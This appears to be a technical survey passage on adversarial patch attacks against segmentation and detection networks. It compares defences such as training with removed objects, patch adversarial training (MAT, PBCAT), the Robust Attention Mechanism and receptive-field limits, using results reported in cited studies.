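Each training batch also included edited images. In the simplest version, the loss ignored the removed pixels and used the original labels everywhere else. Another version also penalised the network for predicting the removed object's category at those pixels.

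The choice of which objects to remove strongly affected accuracy. Removing objects at random lowered mIoU on ordinary images from 0.377 to 0.320, because the method often picked beds, sofas and mountains that left large holes. Favouring small objects brought it back to 0.379. The best version removed the categories that the network already found easy and penalised it for predicting them at the removed pixels. This version scored 0.385, so making context less reliable during training did not reduce its accuracy.

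After this training, removing another object affected the network's segmentation of the road in at most 9 per cent of images and of the sidewalk in at most 14 per cent. For pillows, the figure fell from 53 to 32 per cent. Training and this test used the same kind of inpainting, so the network may partly have learned to tolerate inpainting flaws. A test on unedited photographs with and without cars avoids that problem. The table gives IoU.

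| Model | Road, with cars | Sidewalk, with cars | Road, no cars | Sidewalk, no cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Training with removed objects | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.46 |

The gains of 4 and 6 points on real images without cars are the best evidence that the network became less dependent on cars. It still does considerably worse on images without cars than on images with them, but the scenes without cars may be harder.

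A smaller experiment by Shetty and colleagues is less convincing. They trained networks to recognise only cars, roads and sidewalks, using images that contained at least two of the three. Removing objects in training raised the score on images with a single category from 0.520 to 0.646. But the network trained with objects removed scored 0.82 on the full test set when it had 3,300 training images and only 0.742 when it had 5,000. More data should not lower the score, so results may vary widely between training runs.

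In their image classification experiments, they counted an error whenever a classifier gave a higher score for, say, "keyboard" to a photograph with the keyboard removed than to one that still had the keyboard but had lost another object. The ordinary classifier made this error in 34 per cent of cases. Adding edited images to the training data reduced the rate only to 32 per cent, while a loss term that directly penalised the wrong ordering reduced it to 25 per cent, which suggests that such a term could strengthen the method. *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation* (2021) also compares versions of the same image, by training a network to produce similar features for an object on different backgrounds.

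For segmentation, a comparable loss could require the same predictions before and after an edit at every pixel more than r pixels away from it:

L_same = average of ‖pᵢ(x) − pᵢ(x′)‖² over pixels i farther than r from the edit

Here x′ is the edited image and pᵢ is the list of predicted probabilities at pixel i. Unlike AR, this loss sets a distance explicitly, so the network could still use a nearby car to find the edge of the road. It would have to be used alongside the ordinary loss, because a network that gave the same answer everywhere would satisfy it perfectly. Its effect on remote patches is unknown.

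### Masking can teach either lesson

Hiding the background is simpler than replacing it. *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023) studies masking the background, either in the image or in an intermediate layer of features, to help models recognise objects on unfamiliar backgrounds.

Removing context is harder in segmentation, because background pixels need labels too. One solution is to hide everything outside a window and compute the loss only inside it. Training on small crops has almost the same effect, since the network can't learn to use anything outside the crop. But a network with global pooling that was trained on crops would receive a much wider scene in use than in training, and its response to the extra content would be hard to predict.

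Masks in random positions don't necessarily make a model more local. They encourage it to use local evidence when they cover distant pixels, but to use an object's surroundings when they cover the object. The FCN test with hidden objects showed that a network can learn to use the surroundings, since it scored 37.8 per cent without ever receiving an object's own pixels. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have measured which effect is stronger in dense prediction, or to have tested models trained with random masks against remote patches.

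### Why training on patches is expensive

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training images and keeps the correct labels. For patches, the goal is to find weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over z of L(f_θ(x ⊙ (1 − m) + z ⊙ m), y) ]

where z is the patch, m its mask and E the average over training images. The inner loop holds the weights fixed and changes the patch to increase the loss. The outer loop then holds the patch fixed and changes the weights to reduce the loss. The two alternate throughout training.

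Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass, so training with K steps per image takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. A faint perturbation may need only a few steps because each pixel value can change only slightly. Pixels in a patch can take any value, and Saha and colleagues used up to 250 steps per image in their attack. Training against that attack with all 250 steps would take roughly 251 times as long as ordinary training.

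Universal patches are even harder to train against. A universal patch has to work on many images, so finding one takes many batches, and the best patch changes whenever the model's weights change. Computing a new patch from scratch for every training batch is not feasible. Reusing old patches takes little compute, but the model can learn to resist those patches and remain vulnerable to others.

Saha and colleagues compared Grad-defense with an adversarial training baseline. With 30 attack steps, YOLOv2 scored 70.47 mAP on clean images and 50.47 under a new attack. With 2,000 steps, it scored 64.01 and 41.55. The undefended detector scored 56.24 under attack, so both versions of adversarial training made the detector less robust as well as less accurate.

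Training with a stronger attack gave a worse model, most likely because training ended too soon. The 2,000-step version took almost six days and still had poor clean accuracy. When nearly all of the computation goes to the patches, the detector gets few weight updates. These results show that patch training can take a lot of computation, but they don't show that it fails when it has enough.

### Keeping a store of patches

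*Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* reduces the cost by keeping a store of patches and improving them throughout training. The method, called MAT, repeats these steps:

1. Pick a patch Ξ from the store and place it on a training image.
2. Improve it with a few attack steps, which gives a stronger patch ξ.
3. Update the model's weights on the image with ξ.
4. Move the stored patch part of the way towards ξ, using Ξ ← (1 − σ)Ξ + σξ.

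With σ = 0.25, if the attack raises a stored pixel value from 0.4 to 0.8, the new stored value is 0.5. The stored patches therefore build up changes from many images without fitting any one image too closely. Each patch also has its own fixed target category and step size, which helps keep the patches from all exploiting the same weakness.

In an image-classification test, MAT with five attack steps took about two days on one graphics processor, compared with about 11 hours for ordinary training. Standard adversarial training with five steps took only an hour less than MAT, but its accuracy against the strongest patches was 6 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for MAT. A gradient-free attack also did much less damage to MAT than to the other models, so MAT probably had not merely made the gradients useless to an attacker. But the patches covered 14 per cent of the image at random positions,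 so they would often have covered part of the object.

The detection experiment is more relevant to distant influence. It used YOLOv3 to find traffic lights in 1280 × 704 pixel street scenes. The training patches were 64 × 64 pixels, or 0.45 per cent of the image, and never overlapped an annotated light. The tests used 4,000-step attacks, and the table gives the result of the strongest one. Universal adversarial training (UAT) is an older method that keeps a single patch and improves it one step at a time.

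| Training | Recall, clean | Recall, attacked | mAP, clean | mAP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| UAT | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| MAT, random starting patches | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| MAT, starting from image crops | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

Recall is the better measure of influence at a distance here, because it falls only when the detector misses a real light. The mAP also falls when the detector finds false lights, which appeared on or near the patch. The patch reduced the undefended detector's recall by 10 points, and every form of patch training cut that loss to 2 or 3 points. MAT's big advantage over UAT is in mAP, so it mostly comes from avoiding false lights around the patch. UAT, the older and simpler method, did just as well as MAT at keeping a distant patch from hiding an object.

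This is the most encouraging result for adversarial training against patches that don't touch the object. But it covers only one dataset, with very small objects, and the recall figures don't separate lights beside the patch from lights across the street.

### Patches on the object

*PBCAT* trains detectors to resist patches and clothing patterns that hide a person from them. Each object's box has a 50 per cent chance of receiving a patch at a random position near its centre. For a square box, the patch is 0.4 times the box's width and covers 16 per cent of its area. The method divides the patch into an 8 × 8 grid and keeps the half of the cells with the largest loss gradients. It also adds noise of at most 4/255 of the pixel range to the whole image.

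To save time, each backward pass computes the gradients for the weights and the perturbation together. Training Faster R-CNN this way took 44 hours on eight graphics processors, against 34 for a method that trains on the faint noise alone. Both methods start from an adversarially trained backbone, so the noise-only model is a fairer comparison than the undefended one. The tests used AdvPatch, an attack that puts a patch on each person. The table gives AP in per cent, and the last three rows show what each part of the method contributed.

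| Training | Clean | AdvPatch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 |
| Faint noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 |
| Square patches only | – | 35.4 |
| Square patches and faint noise | – | 72.8 |
| Selected patch cells and faint noise | 95.4 | 77.6 |

Training with patches alone gave a lower score than ordinary training, but combining them with noise more than doubled it. Against an adversarial clothing pattern, AP was 30.5 with noise alone and about 60 with the full method, although no such pattern appeared in training.

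All of these attacks were placed on the person, so they provide no direct evidence about the influence of distant regions. Training with patches on objects could even make a model rely more on distant regions. If a patch hides or corrupts part of a pedestrian, the model can use either the rest of the pedestrian or the surrounding street, and the loss rewards both equally.

The faint noise may have the opposite effect, since it covers distant pixels too. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately

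L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵤ δᵤ × ∂L/∂xᵤ

If each δᵤ can be at most ε in size, the loss is highest when every δᵤ has size ε and the same sign as the gradient at its pixel. The loss is then L(x) + ε Σᵤ |∂L/∂xᵤ|, so training on this noise is much like penalising the absolute gradient at every pixel. Confining the noise to pixels outside the boxes would penalise only the outside gradient, without the extra computation of differentiating through it.

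Adversarial training would be a good alternative to the pixel-level penalty that failed on YOLOv2. In the classifier experiments by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, it worked well with ReLUs, while the gradient penalty did not. It would still limit only the model's response to faint changes, so the model would also need testing with full-strength patches.

### Two explanations for a gain

A model may score higher under attack because it ignores distant regions, or because it has learned to resist the kind of pattern that patches contain, wherever they lie. The invented numbers below show how the two cases would differ. Each number is the largest fall in an object's score that one kind of content could cause. The detection disappears if the score falls by 4.

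| Content | Undefended | Ignores distant regions | Resists familiar patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patch, far away | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar patch, far away | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Ordinary objects, far away | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Familiar patch, on the object | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Both defended models would score the same on a test that places familiar patches far from the object. Only the other rows show that one of them can still fail to recognise the object when the patch is new. An attacker who optimises new patches against each model may find the unfamiliar pattern, but may miss it if the search is weak.

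In *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse trained detectors together with a second network that generates patches, and placed the patches at random positions, on or off objects. Their attack makes a detector find a false object at the patch, so it doesn't test the influence of distant regions. The defended Faster R-CNN resisted patches made for the undefended model, scoring 33.06 mAP, close to the 36.39 it scored with a patch of random noise. Against patches made for the defended model itself, it scored only 5.63. The researchers suggest that their generator didn't produce a wide enough range of attacks.

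Saha and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tried to recognise patches by their appearance. They trained a separate network that spotted patched images with 98 per cent accuracy. When they optimised new patches to fool both this network and YOLOv2, the network's accuracy fell to under 6 per cent, and the patches harmed YOLOv2 almost as much as before. They also tried blurring the image, which, like the separate network, did not reduce YOLOv2's dependence on the corner. Blurring raised mAP under attack from 56.24 to 71.53, but patches designed to account for the blur brought it down to 53.25.

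The result with pasted objects is harder to explain this way, because that training used no adversarial patches. The small drop under attack is therefore fairly good evidence that the detector relied less on distant regions. It isn't conclusive, because a patch in a corner is also pasted into a scene where it doesn't belong, and the detector may have learned to tolerate such insertions.

None of these studies measured the effective receptive field before and after training. Saha and colleagues show heat maps for the undefended detector and Grad-defense, but not for the models trained on pasted objects or patches. AR is the closest to a direct measurement, but it doesn't measure distance, and Shetty and colleagues didn't attack their networks. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 11 defences against 94 types of patch, but it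 doesn't settle the matter either, because the patches lay on the objects and none of the defences was adversarial training of the detector.

A direct comparison would train the same detector on four kinds of images: ordinary ones, ones with pasted objects, ones with patches on the objects, and ones with patches away from them. It would then measure each model's outside share, the effect of replacing distant regions with ordinary content, and robustness to new patches on and off the objects. If training with patches away from the objects lowered the first two measurements, the model would have become more local. If it left them unchanged but improved robustness to patches in both positions, the improvement would more likely come from resistance to patch-like patterns.

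## Limiting how much attention one image region can receive

In a transformer, a patch can influence a distant pixel through attention. The network computes a weight for how much attention each location gives to every other, so a designer can limit these weights directly instead of changing only the loss or the training images.

### How one patch can dominate a weighted sum

A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. From every token i, an attention layer computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It scores how well each query matches each key, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and outputs a weighted sum of the values:

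Aᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Mᵢⱼ = exp(Aᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Aᵢₖ)

yᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. These formulas don't include distance, although tokens usually carry information about their position.

Suppose an image has 100 tokens, and for one road pixel they all have a score of 0 and a value of 1, where a positive output means road. Each token gets 1 per cent of the weight, and the output is 1. If an attacker changes the value of one token on the far side of the image to −2, the output only falls to 0.97. But if the attacker also raises that token's score to 5, its weight becomes e⁵ / (e⁵ + 99), or 60 per cent. The output is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−2) = −0.8, so the model no longer labels the pixel as road.

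Trained transformers can be attacked in this way. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explain in *Give Me Your Attention* that the queries in a layer often lie close together, with the keys in a separate cluster. An attacker who moves one key towards the queries can make it the best match for most of them.

They tested this on DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a convolutional network into a transformer. A 64 × 64 patch near the top-left corner covered less than 0.64 per cent of the image, and they ignored detections that mostly overlapped it. One version of the attack used an ordinary loss on the detector's output. Another only raised the scores between all queries and a single key under the patch, in the first transformer layer. The table gives mAP, in per cent, on 100 images.

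| DETR backbone | Clean | Output loss | Attention loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 29.5 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-50, dilated | 54.3 | 17.7 | 15.0 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-101, dilated | 56.7 | 34.7 | 10.2 | 4.2 |

The attention loss did more damage than the output loss on all four models, even though it doesn't use the detector's output. This is good evidence that drawing attention to a patch can be enough to hide objects elsewhere. With a 48 × 48 patch, however, the attention loss alone had no advantage on the two ResNet-50 models.

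Attention also seems to help with natural corruption. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) found in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* that image classifiers with attention largely ignored naturally corrupted regions but focused more on adversarially corrupted ones. This supports the explanation suggested earlier for why SegFormer resisted localised noise well but optimised patterns poorly.

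### Receptive fields and targeted attacks

Yuan and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of segmentation transformers to their wide receptive fields. They mapped the effective receptive field of the central output pixel, averaged over 1,000 images from ADE20K. It was fairly small for ConvNeXt, a convolutional backbone. It was wider for Swin, a transformer that limits attention to local windows, and covered almost the whole image for ViT, which uses global attention.

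They then attacked these and other models with a 150 × 150 patch in the lower right corner. They ran the attack, called DAG, for 400 steps to try to make the model output one of two false label maps. The Permute map replaces each category in the scene with a random category that isn't there, so the shapes stay the same and the result looks plausible. The Strip map consists of stripes labelled with absent categories. The score is the mIoU between the model's output and the attacker's target, so a lower score is better for the defender.

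| Segmentation model and backbone | Attention | Permute (%) | Strip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt | none | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| FCN, ResNet-101 | none | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| FPN, PoolFormer | none | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| UPerNet, Swin | local | 20.8 | 16.5 |
| SeMask, Swin | local | 29.3 | 26.1 |
| Nonlocal, ResNet-50 | global | 40.4 | 38.7 |
| Segmenter, ViT | global | 74.6 | 64.2 |
| UPerNet, DeiT | global | 79.2 | 85.1 |

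The ranking fits their explanation, but attention and reach change together in these models. PoolFormer, for example, replaces attention with pooling over small neighbourhoods, which also shortens reach. The ERF results are shown only as images, without numbers, so readers can't check how closely ERF width tracks vulnerability.

PSPNet helps separate the effect of global reach from that of attention, because it has global reach without attention. Nakka and Salzmann's distant attacks worked nearly as well on PSPNet as on the attention-based PSANet, but only PSANet stayed as vulnerable when they limited the total size of the perturbation. Global reach therefore seems to be enough for a strong perturbation to affect distant regions, while attention may allow a weaker one to do the same damage.

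### The Robust Attention Mechanism

Yuan and colleagues propose the Robust Attention Mechanism (RAM), which adds two steps to an attention layer. Max Attention Suppression (MAS) compresses every score before softmax:

A′ = ½ × (A / (1 + |A|) + 1) × L, where L = log((N − 1) × T / (1 − T))

N is the number of tokens and T is the largest weight that any one of them may receive. The fraction A / (1 + |A|) always lies between −1 and 1, so A′ lies between 0 and L. A token gets the most weight when its own compressed score is L and the other N − 1 are 0. Its weight is then

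e^L / (e^L + N − 1) = T

so no input can push a single weight above T. Yuan and colleagues use T = 0.3. In the road example, a weight of 0.3 on the patch would give 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1, and the pixel would stay road. But MAS doesn't limit the values. If the attacker could lower the patch's value to −3, the output would be −0.2.

The second step, Random Attention Dropout (RAD), sets each weight to zero with probability p = 0.5:

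M′ = dropout(M, p), y = M′V

where V contains the values of all the tokens. Ordinary dropout acts only during training. RAD stays on when the model is in use, so that it sometimes removes the patch's contribution, and the same image can give slightly different label maps each time.

MAS is also active during training and use. The training loss and images stay the same, but the network has to learn weights that work with the new layer. RAM is therefore partly a change to the architecture and partly a change to training, whereas Grad-defense and pasted objects leave the finished network's structure unchanged.

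### What RAM achieves

The table gives results on ADE20K, with the undefended score before the arrow and the score with RAM after it.

| Model | Clean mIoU (%) | Permute (%) | Strip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlocal, ResNet-50 | 42.1 → 42.0 | 40.4 → 14.6 | 28.7 → 7.1 |
| SegFormer | 48.3 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 33.7 | 40.0 → 22.6 |
| Segmenter, ViT | 49.7 → 49.1 | 70.4 → 53.8 | 60.5 → 45.8 |
| UPerNet, DeiT | 45.4 → 44.7 | 79.2 → 51.7 | 85.1 → 48.3 |
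| SeMask, Swin | 49.4 → 48.6 | 30.6 → 18.3 | 26.1 → 14.9 |
| UPerNet, Swin | 47.6 → 46.8 | 22.8 → 14.3 | 17.2 → 9.9 |

Some undefended scores differ from those in the receptive field comparison, by as much as 10 points for Nonlocal in the Strip setting, and the paper doesn't explain why. RAM's gains are mostly larger than that, and it lowers clean mIoU by less than a point.

These scores measure whether the model outputs the attacker's chosen labels, not whether its labels are correct. On SegFormer, RAM raised pixel accuracy outside the patch from 7.6 to 13.9 per cent under the Permute attack, compared with 82 per cent on clean images. The defended network still mislabelled 86 per cent of those pixels, though it gave fewer of them the labels the attacker wanted. The best defended model in that test, UPerNet with Swin, scored 49.5 per cent under attack, compared with 41.6 per cent without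 RAM.

The benefit is clearer under an untargeted attack, which tries to cause any error. On Cityscapes with a 100 × 100 patch, RAM raised mIoU under attack from 23.6 to 32.7 for SegFormer and from 37.8 to 51.0 for SeMask with Swin. DDC-AT, an adversarial training method for segmentation, reached 32.9 and 49.7 on the same models but took about three times as long to train. Combining RAM and DDC-AT gave 33.5 and 52.4. The small extra gain suggests that the two methods remove many of the same weaknesses.

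RAM also did better than two simpler changes to attention borrowed from image classification. One, from Gu and colleagues, divides the attention scores by a fixed temperature so that softmax spreads the weight more evenly. On Segmenter, it lowered the Permute score from 70.4 to 57.0 but also lowered clean mIoU by almost 5 points. The other, based on *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (2021), multiplies the scores by learned parameters. It made Segmenter easier to attack but nearly matched RAM on UPerNet with Swin.

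Most of RAM's benefit comes from MAS. In an ablation on SegFormer, MAS alone lowered the Permute score from 49.3 to 34.1, dropout alone lowered it to 46.8, and both together lowered it to 33.7. Adding dropout to MAS thus lowered the score by only 0.4 points, which hardly seems worth making the model's output random. Reversing the order of the two steps gave a score of 45.6, so the result depends on how the layer is built.

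### A patch covers many tokens

The limit T applies to each weight separately, but a patch can cover many tokens. A transformer that divides a 512 × 512 image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels has 1,024 tokens, and a 150 × 150 patch in the corner completely covers 81 of them. The table shows how much of one distant pixel's attention the patch would receive if its tokens had a score of 9 and all the others had a score of 0.

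| Attention layer | One patch token | 81 patch tokens together |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 99.9% |
| With MAS, T = 0.3 | 1.5% | 57% |

MAS keeps a single token's weight far below the 30 per cent limit here, because it raises the clean tokens' scores from 0 to the middle of the new range. But 81 tokens together still take more than half of the weight. In principle they could take 97 per cent, if their scores were extremely high and the clean tokens' scores were extremely low.

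Dropout has the same weakness. It removes each patch token half of the time, but it would leave about 40 of the 81 tokens at any given pixel, which may be why it helped so little.

The results for different patch sizes fit this account. RAM reduced SegFormer's Permute score by 57 per cent when the patch was 100 pixels wide (from 31.7 to 13.7), but by only 23 per cent when it was 175 pixels wide (from 55.6 to 42.7). A better limit would cap the total weight of any block of neighbouring tokens as large as the expected patch. But it would also restrict how much a pixel could draw on a large object such as a bus, so clean accuracy might fall further.

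### Whether the attacks were strong enough

Yuan and colleagues tested RAM on three models with ten attacks, and RAM improved the score against every attack. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes a gradient-free search, was the strongest on SegFormer with RAM, reaching a Permute score of 39.1, compared with 58.4 on the undefended model.

Two of the ten attacks were adaptive. MaxVarDAG adds a term to the DAG objective that increases the variance of the attention weights, and MaxAttnDAG adds one that increases the attention weight on the patch. On SegFormer with RAM, their Permute scores were 30.8 and 31.2, so both did worse than plain DAG, which scored 33.7. A well-tuned adaptive attack shouldn't do worse than DAG, because an attacker can recover DAG by setting the extra term's weight to zero. These results are therefore weak evidence of how RAM would hold up against a determined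 attacker.

The likely problem is that both terms use the weights after softmax. Lovisotto and colleagues found that, in most of the transformer layers they examined, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. An ordinary attack therefore works almost as if the weights were constant. *Patch-Fool* (2022), an earlier attack on transformer classifiers, also uses a loss on the weights after softmax. In Lovisotto and colleagues' comparison, DeiT-B's accuracy was 52.9 per cent under that loss and 13.1 per cent under their best loss on the scores before softmax.

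MAS can shrink the gradient further. The slope of A / (1 + |A|) is 1 / (1 + |A|)², so the slope at a score of 9 is a hundredth of the slope at 0. An attack could get around this by using the real layer in the forward pass and a steeper function in the backward pass. The attack should also average over many dropout masks. Yuan and colleagues used EOT, but they mention only random changes to the image, not the network's dropout.

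There is some evidence that RAM does more than hide gradients. When Yuan and colleagues adapted Lovisotto and colleagues' attack, which acts on the scores before softmax, it reached only 34.1 on SegFormer with RAM. But the original attack needed different settings for different architectures, so a version tuned to RAM might do better.

More recently, researchers have tried to make patches that work on both transformers and convolutional networks. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) studied how patches transfer between SegFormer and six real-time convolutional models, and *OmniPatch* (2026) proposes a universal patch meant to fool both kinds. A patch that can change distant labels in a network without attention doesn't depend on high attention weights, so it would also be a useful test of RAM.

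### Losses that change where attention goes

A training loss can also change the attention pattern without a new layer. In *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) describe a problem they call token overfocusing, in which nearly all output tokens attend to the same few input tokens. When they added noise to the image, attention often shifted to a completely different set of tokens.

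Their attention diversification loss (ADL) penalises output tokens for having similar attention patterns. For each output token i, it keeps only the weights of at least τ/N, which gives a vector Âᵢ. It then compares this vector with the average Ā over all output tokens:

L_ADL = (1/N) Σᵢ (Âᵢ · Ā) / (‖Âᵢ‖ ‖Ā‖)

The method averages the result over the layers and adds it to the ordinary loss. If every output token attends to the same input token, L_ADL is 1. If each attends to a different one, L_ADL is 1/√N for N tokens, or about 0.07 for 196 tokens.

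The formula doesn't include distance, but training with it made each token attend mostly to itself, which is one easy way to make the patterns differ. When Guo and colleagues combined ADL with token-aware average pooling (TAP), a small added module that mixes each token with its neighbours before attention, the attention spread to the area around each token. In the last layer of an image classifier trained with both, two attention heads (parallel sets of weights) were local, but the other six still drew on the whole image.

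Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for segmentation on Cityscapes. They tested it on Cityscapes-C, which adds artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, and on ACDC, which contains real scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. The table gives mIoU in per cent.

| Model | Cityscapes | Cityscapes-C | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAN-B-Hybrid | 82.2 | 67.3 | 60.6 |
| With TAP | 82.7 | 69.2 | 62.7 |
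| With ADL | 82.4 | 69.4 | 63.1 |
| With both | 82.9 | 69.7 | 63.6 |

ADL alone changes only training, and it improved both robustness scores by more than 2 points without reducing clean accuracy. But these corruptions affect the whole image, and the experiments didn't include patches. A patch that attracts every token would raise L_ADL sharply, but the loss only acts on training images, which contain no such patch. The threshold also allows some concentrated attention. With τ = 2 and 1,024 tokens, the loss doesn't penalise any weight below about 0.2 per cent, so the 81 tokens under a patch could together receive almost 16 per cent of a pixel's attention without affecting the loss.

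Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025), in *PatchGuard*, argue for spreading attention as widely as possible. Their transformer marks defects in industrial and medical images, and their training loss includes the term

R = 1 / Σ Aᵢⱼₖ, summed over all weights Aᵢⱼₖ ≤ δ

where i is the attention head, j the output token and k the input token, and δ is 1 divided by the number of input tokens. The term falls as the small weights grow, which pushes attention towards a uniform spread. They combined it with adversarial training on faint noise over the whole image. Adding the term raised the score for locating defects under attack (AUROC, where 50 is chance) from 65.3 to 73.8 on one industrial dataset and from 83.4 to 94.5 on brain scans. Clean scores fell by less than a point on both. A weight five times as large removed most or all of the gain.

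Their theoretical argument is weaker than this ablation because it shows only that an upper bound on the perturbation an attacker needs is larger when attention is spread out. The perturbation the attacker actually needs may be no larger.

This result and the claim that wide attention makes a model vulnerable concern different attacks, so they don't necessarily conflict. Faint noise alters every token slightly, so restricting each token's attention to its neighbours helps little. The restriction can help more against a remote patch, which leaves those neighbours clean. Yuan and colleagues make a similar point about *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, in which local attention made classifiers less robust to perturbations of the whole image.

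### A limit on influence is not a limit on distance

RAM treats a token next to the pixel the same as one on the far side of the image. If attention is uniform over 1,024 tokens, each weight is about 0.1 per cent, far below RAM's limit, yet almost 98 per cent of the weight lies outside a 25-token neighbourhood of the pixel. Conversely, a pixel that attends only to the token beside it breaks RAM's limit, even though its attention is as local as possible.

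RAM's success is therefore weak evidence that a wide ERF causes the vulnerability. MAS flattens attention, so a network with RAM may well have a wider ERF than the original. Yuan and colleagues show attention maps for the defended networks but no ERFs. Dividing the attention scores by a temperature also spreads attention, and it made most of the models they tested harder to attack. Both results suggest that the vulnerability depends on how much attention a single patch can receive. A wide ERF lets a patch receive heavy attention from distant parts of the image, but narrowing the ERF is only one way to prevent this.

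A loss that does limit distance could penalise the attention that each token i gives to tokens outside an allowed region N(i):

L_dist = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ, summed over tokens j outside N(i)

This would take much less computation than penalising gradients, because the network already computes the weights. As with Grad-defense, though, nearby features in a later layer may already contain information from far away. Penalising every layer would reduce this, but information could still travel a long distance by moving a short way in each layer.

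Like the other training losses, this one would not constrain attention on unfamiliar patches, whereas MAS enforces its limit on every input. A layer could combine the two by making the limit stricter with distance, so that a pixel could still attend strongly to its surroundings while distant tokens would share a small, fixed amount of weight.

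## Comparing training with architectures that fix the receptive field

The strictest limit of this kind gives distant pixels no weight. An architecture built from small filters enforces this limit for every input, including patches unlike anything in the training data. In the gated example, such a network would have no "far" term for a patch to activate.

### How many outputs a patch can reach

Suppose a network gives one output per pixel, and each output depends only on a square window r pixels wide, centred on it. With r = 17, the output at position i along one axis depends on pixels i − 8 to i + 8. A patch covering pixels a to a + 99 can therefore affect only the outputs from a − 8 to a + 107, which is 116 positions. In two dimensions, a patch p pixels wide can reach at most

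(p + r − 1)²

outputs. For p = 100 and r = 17, that is 116² = 13,456. A 416 × 416 map has 173,056 outputs, so the patch can reach 7.8 per cent of them. All the others stay exactly the same, whatever the patch contains.

The patch covers 10,000 of the outputs it can affect. The other 3,456, only 2 per cent of the map, all lie within 8 pixels of the patch's edge. The protection weakens as the window grows.

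| Window width r | Outputs within reach of a 100-pixel patch | Share of a 416 × 416 map |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11,664 | 6.7% |
| 17 | 13,456 | 7.8% |
| 33 | 17,424 | 10.1% |
| 101 | 40,000 | 23.1% |
| 317 or more | 173,056 | 100% |

The last row assumes a patch at the centre. The VGG-based FCN has a 404-pixel window, so its architecture doesn't exclude any part of an image this size.

Most networks have fewer outputs than pixels. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *PatchGuard: A Provably Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, which shares only its name with Nafez and colleagues' method, give the number of outputs within reach along one axis as

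w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

where s is the distance in pixels between neighbouring windows and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. In the worst position, the patch's left edge just touches the last pixel of one window. It then reaches no more than n windows if its width is at most n × s − r + 1, and solving for n gives the formula. With s = 8, the same patch and window give w = 15, or 225 cells. On a grid of 52 × 52 cells, that is 8.3 per cent.

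### Operations that break the limit

One operation that combines information from the whole image removes the guarantee of a fixed receptive field, even if every filter in the network is small. Global average pooling is the simplest example. If a patch raises 7.8 per cent of the values in a feature map by 100, the average rises by 7.8, and the network passes that average to every location.

Channel attention similarly multiplies each channel by a factor that the network computes from image-wide averages. If the factor lies between 0 and 1, a patch that pushes it towards 0 can almost switch off the channel across the whole image.

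Normalisation can also let a patch affect distant locations, which is easy to overlook. Some networks subtract a channel's mean over the image and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 1 and a distant location has a value of 2, which normalisation leaves unchanged. If a patch then sets 7.8 per cent of the channel to 50, the mean rises to about 3.9 and the standard deviation to about 13.4, so the distant location's normalised value becomes (2 − 3.9) / 13.4, or about −0.14. Batch normalisation doesn't have this problem after training, because it then normally uses averages stored during training.

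Global attention also breaks the limit. Capping the weights, as RAM does, makes a distant patch's influence smaller but not zero.

A patch can also affect detections elsewhere in the image after the network has run, because detectors usually discard a box that overlaps a higher-scoring box of the same category. A patch could therefore create a large, high-scoring false box that makes the detector discard a genuine one nearby, without changing the genuine box's score.

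A quick test that can catch many of these mistakes is to replace everything outside one output's window with noise and run the model again. That output should be the same, apart from rounding errors.

### YOLOv2 with smaller filters

Saha and colleagues put a fixed limit on YOLOv2's receptive field by setting all filters after layer 16 to 1 × 1, so that those filters don't enlarge it. The table compares the resulting mAP under the universal corner patch with their other results.

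| Model | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.85 | 56.24 |
| Later filters cut to 1 × 1 | 59.55 | 59.57 |
| Grad-defense | 76.09 | 64.84 |

The attack did not lower the 1 × 1 model's overall score, and no category's AP changed by more than 1.3 points. But the model scored so much lower than Grad-defense without the attack that it was still 5.3 points behind under attack.

The lack of any loss depends partly on where the patch was. For the standard YOLOv2 layers, the receptive field formula gives the 1 × 1 version a window of about 182 pixels, more than 40 per cent of the image's width. A 100-pixel patch in the top-left corner can reach only about 36 of the 169 cells in the detection grid, while one near the centre could reach up to 81, because w = ⌈281 / 32⌉ = 9, and so might have caused some loss.

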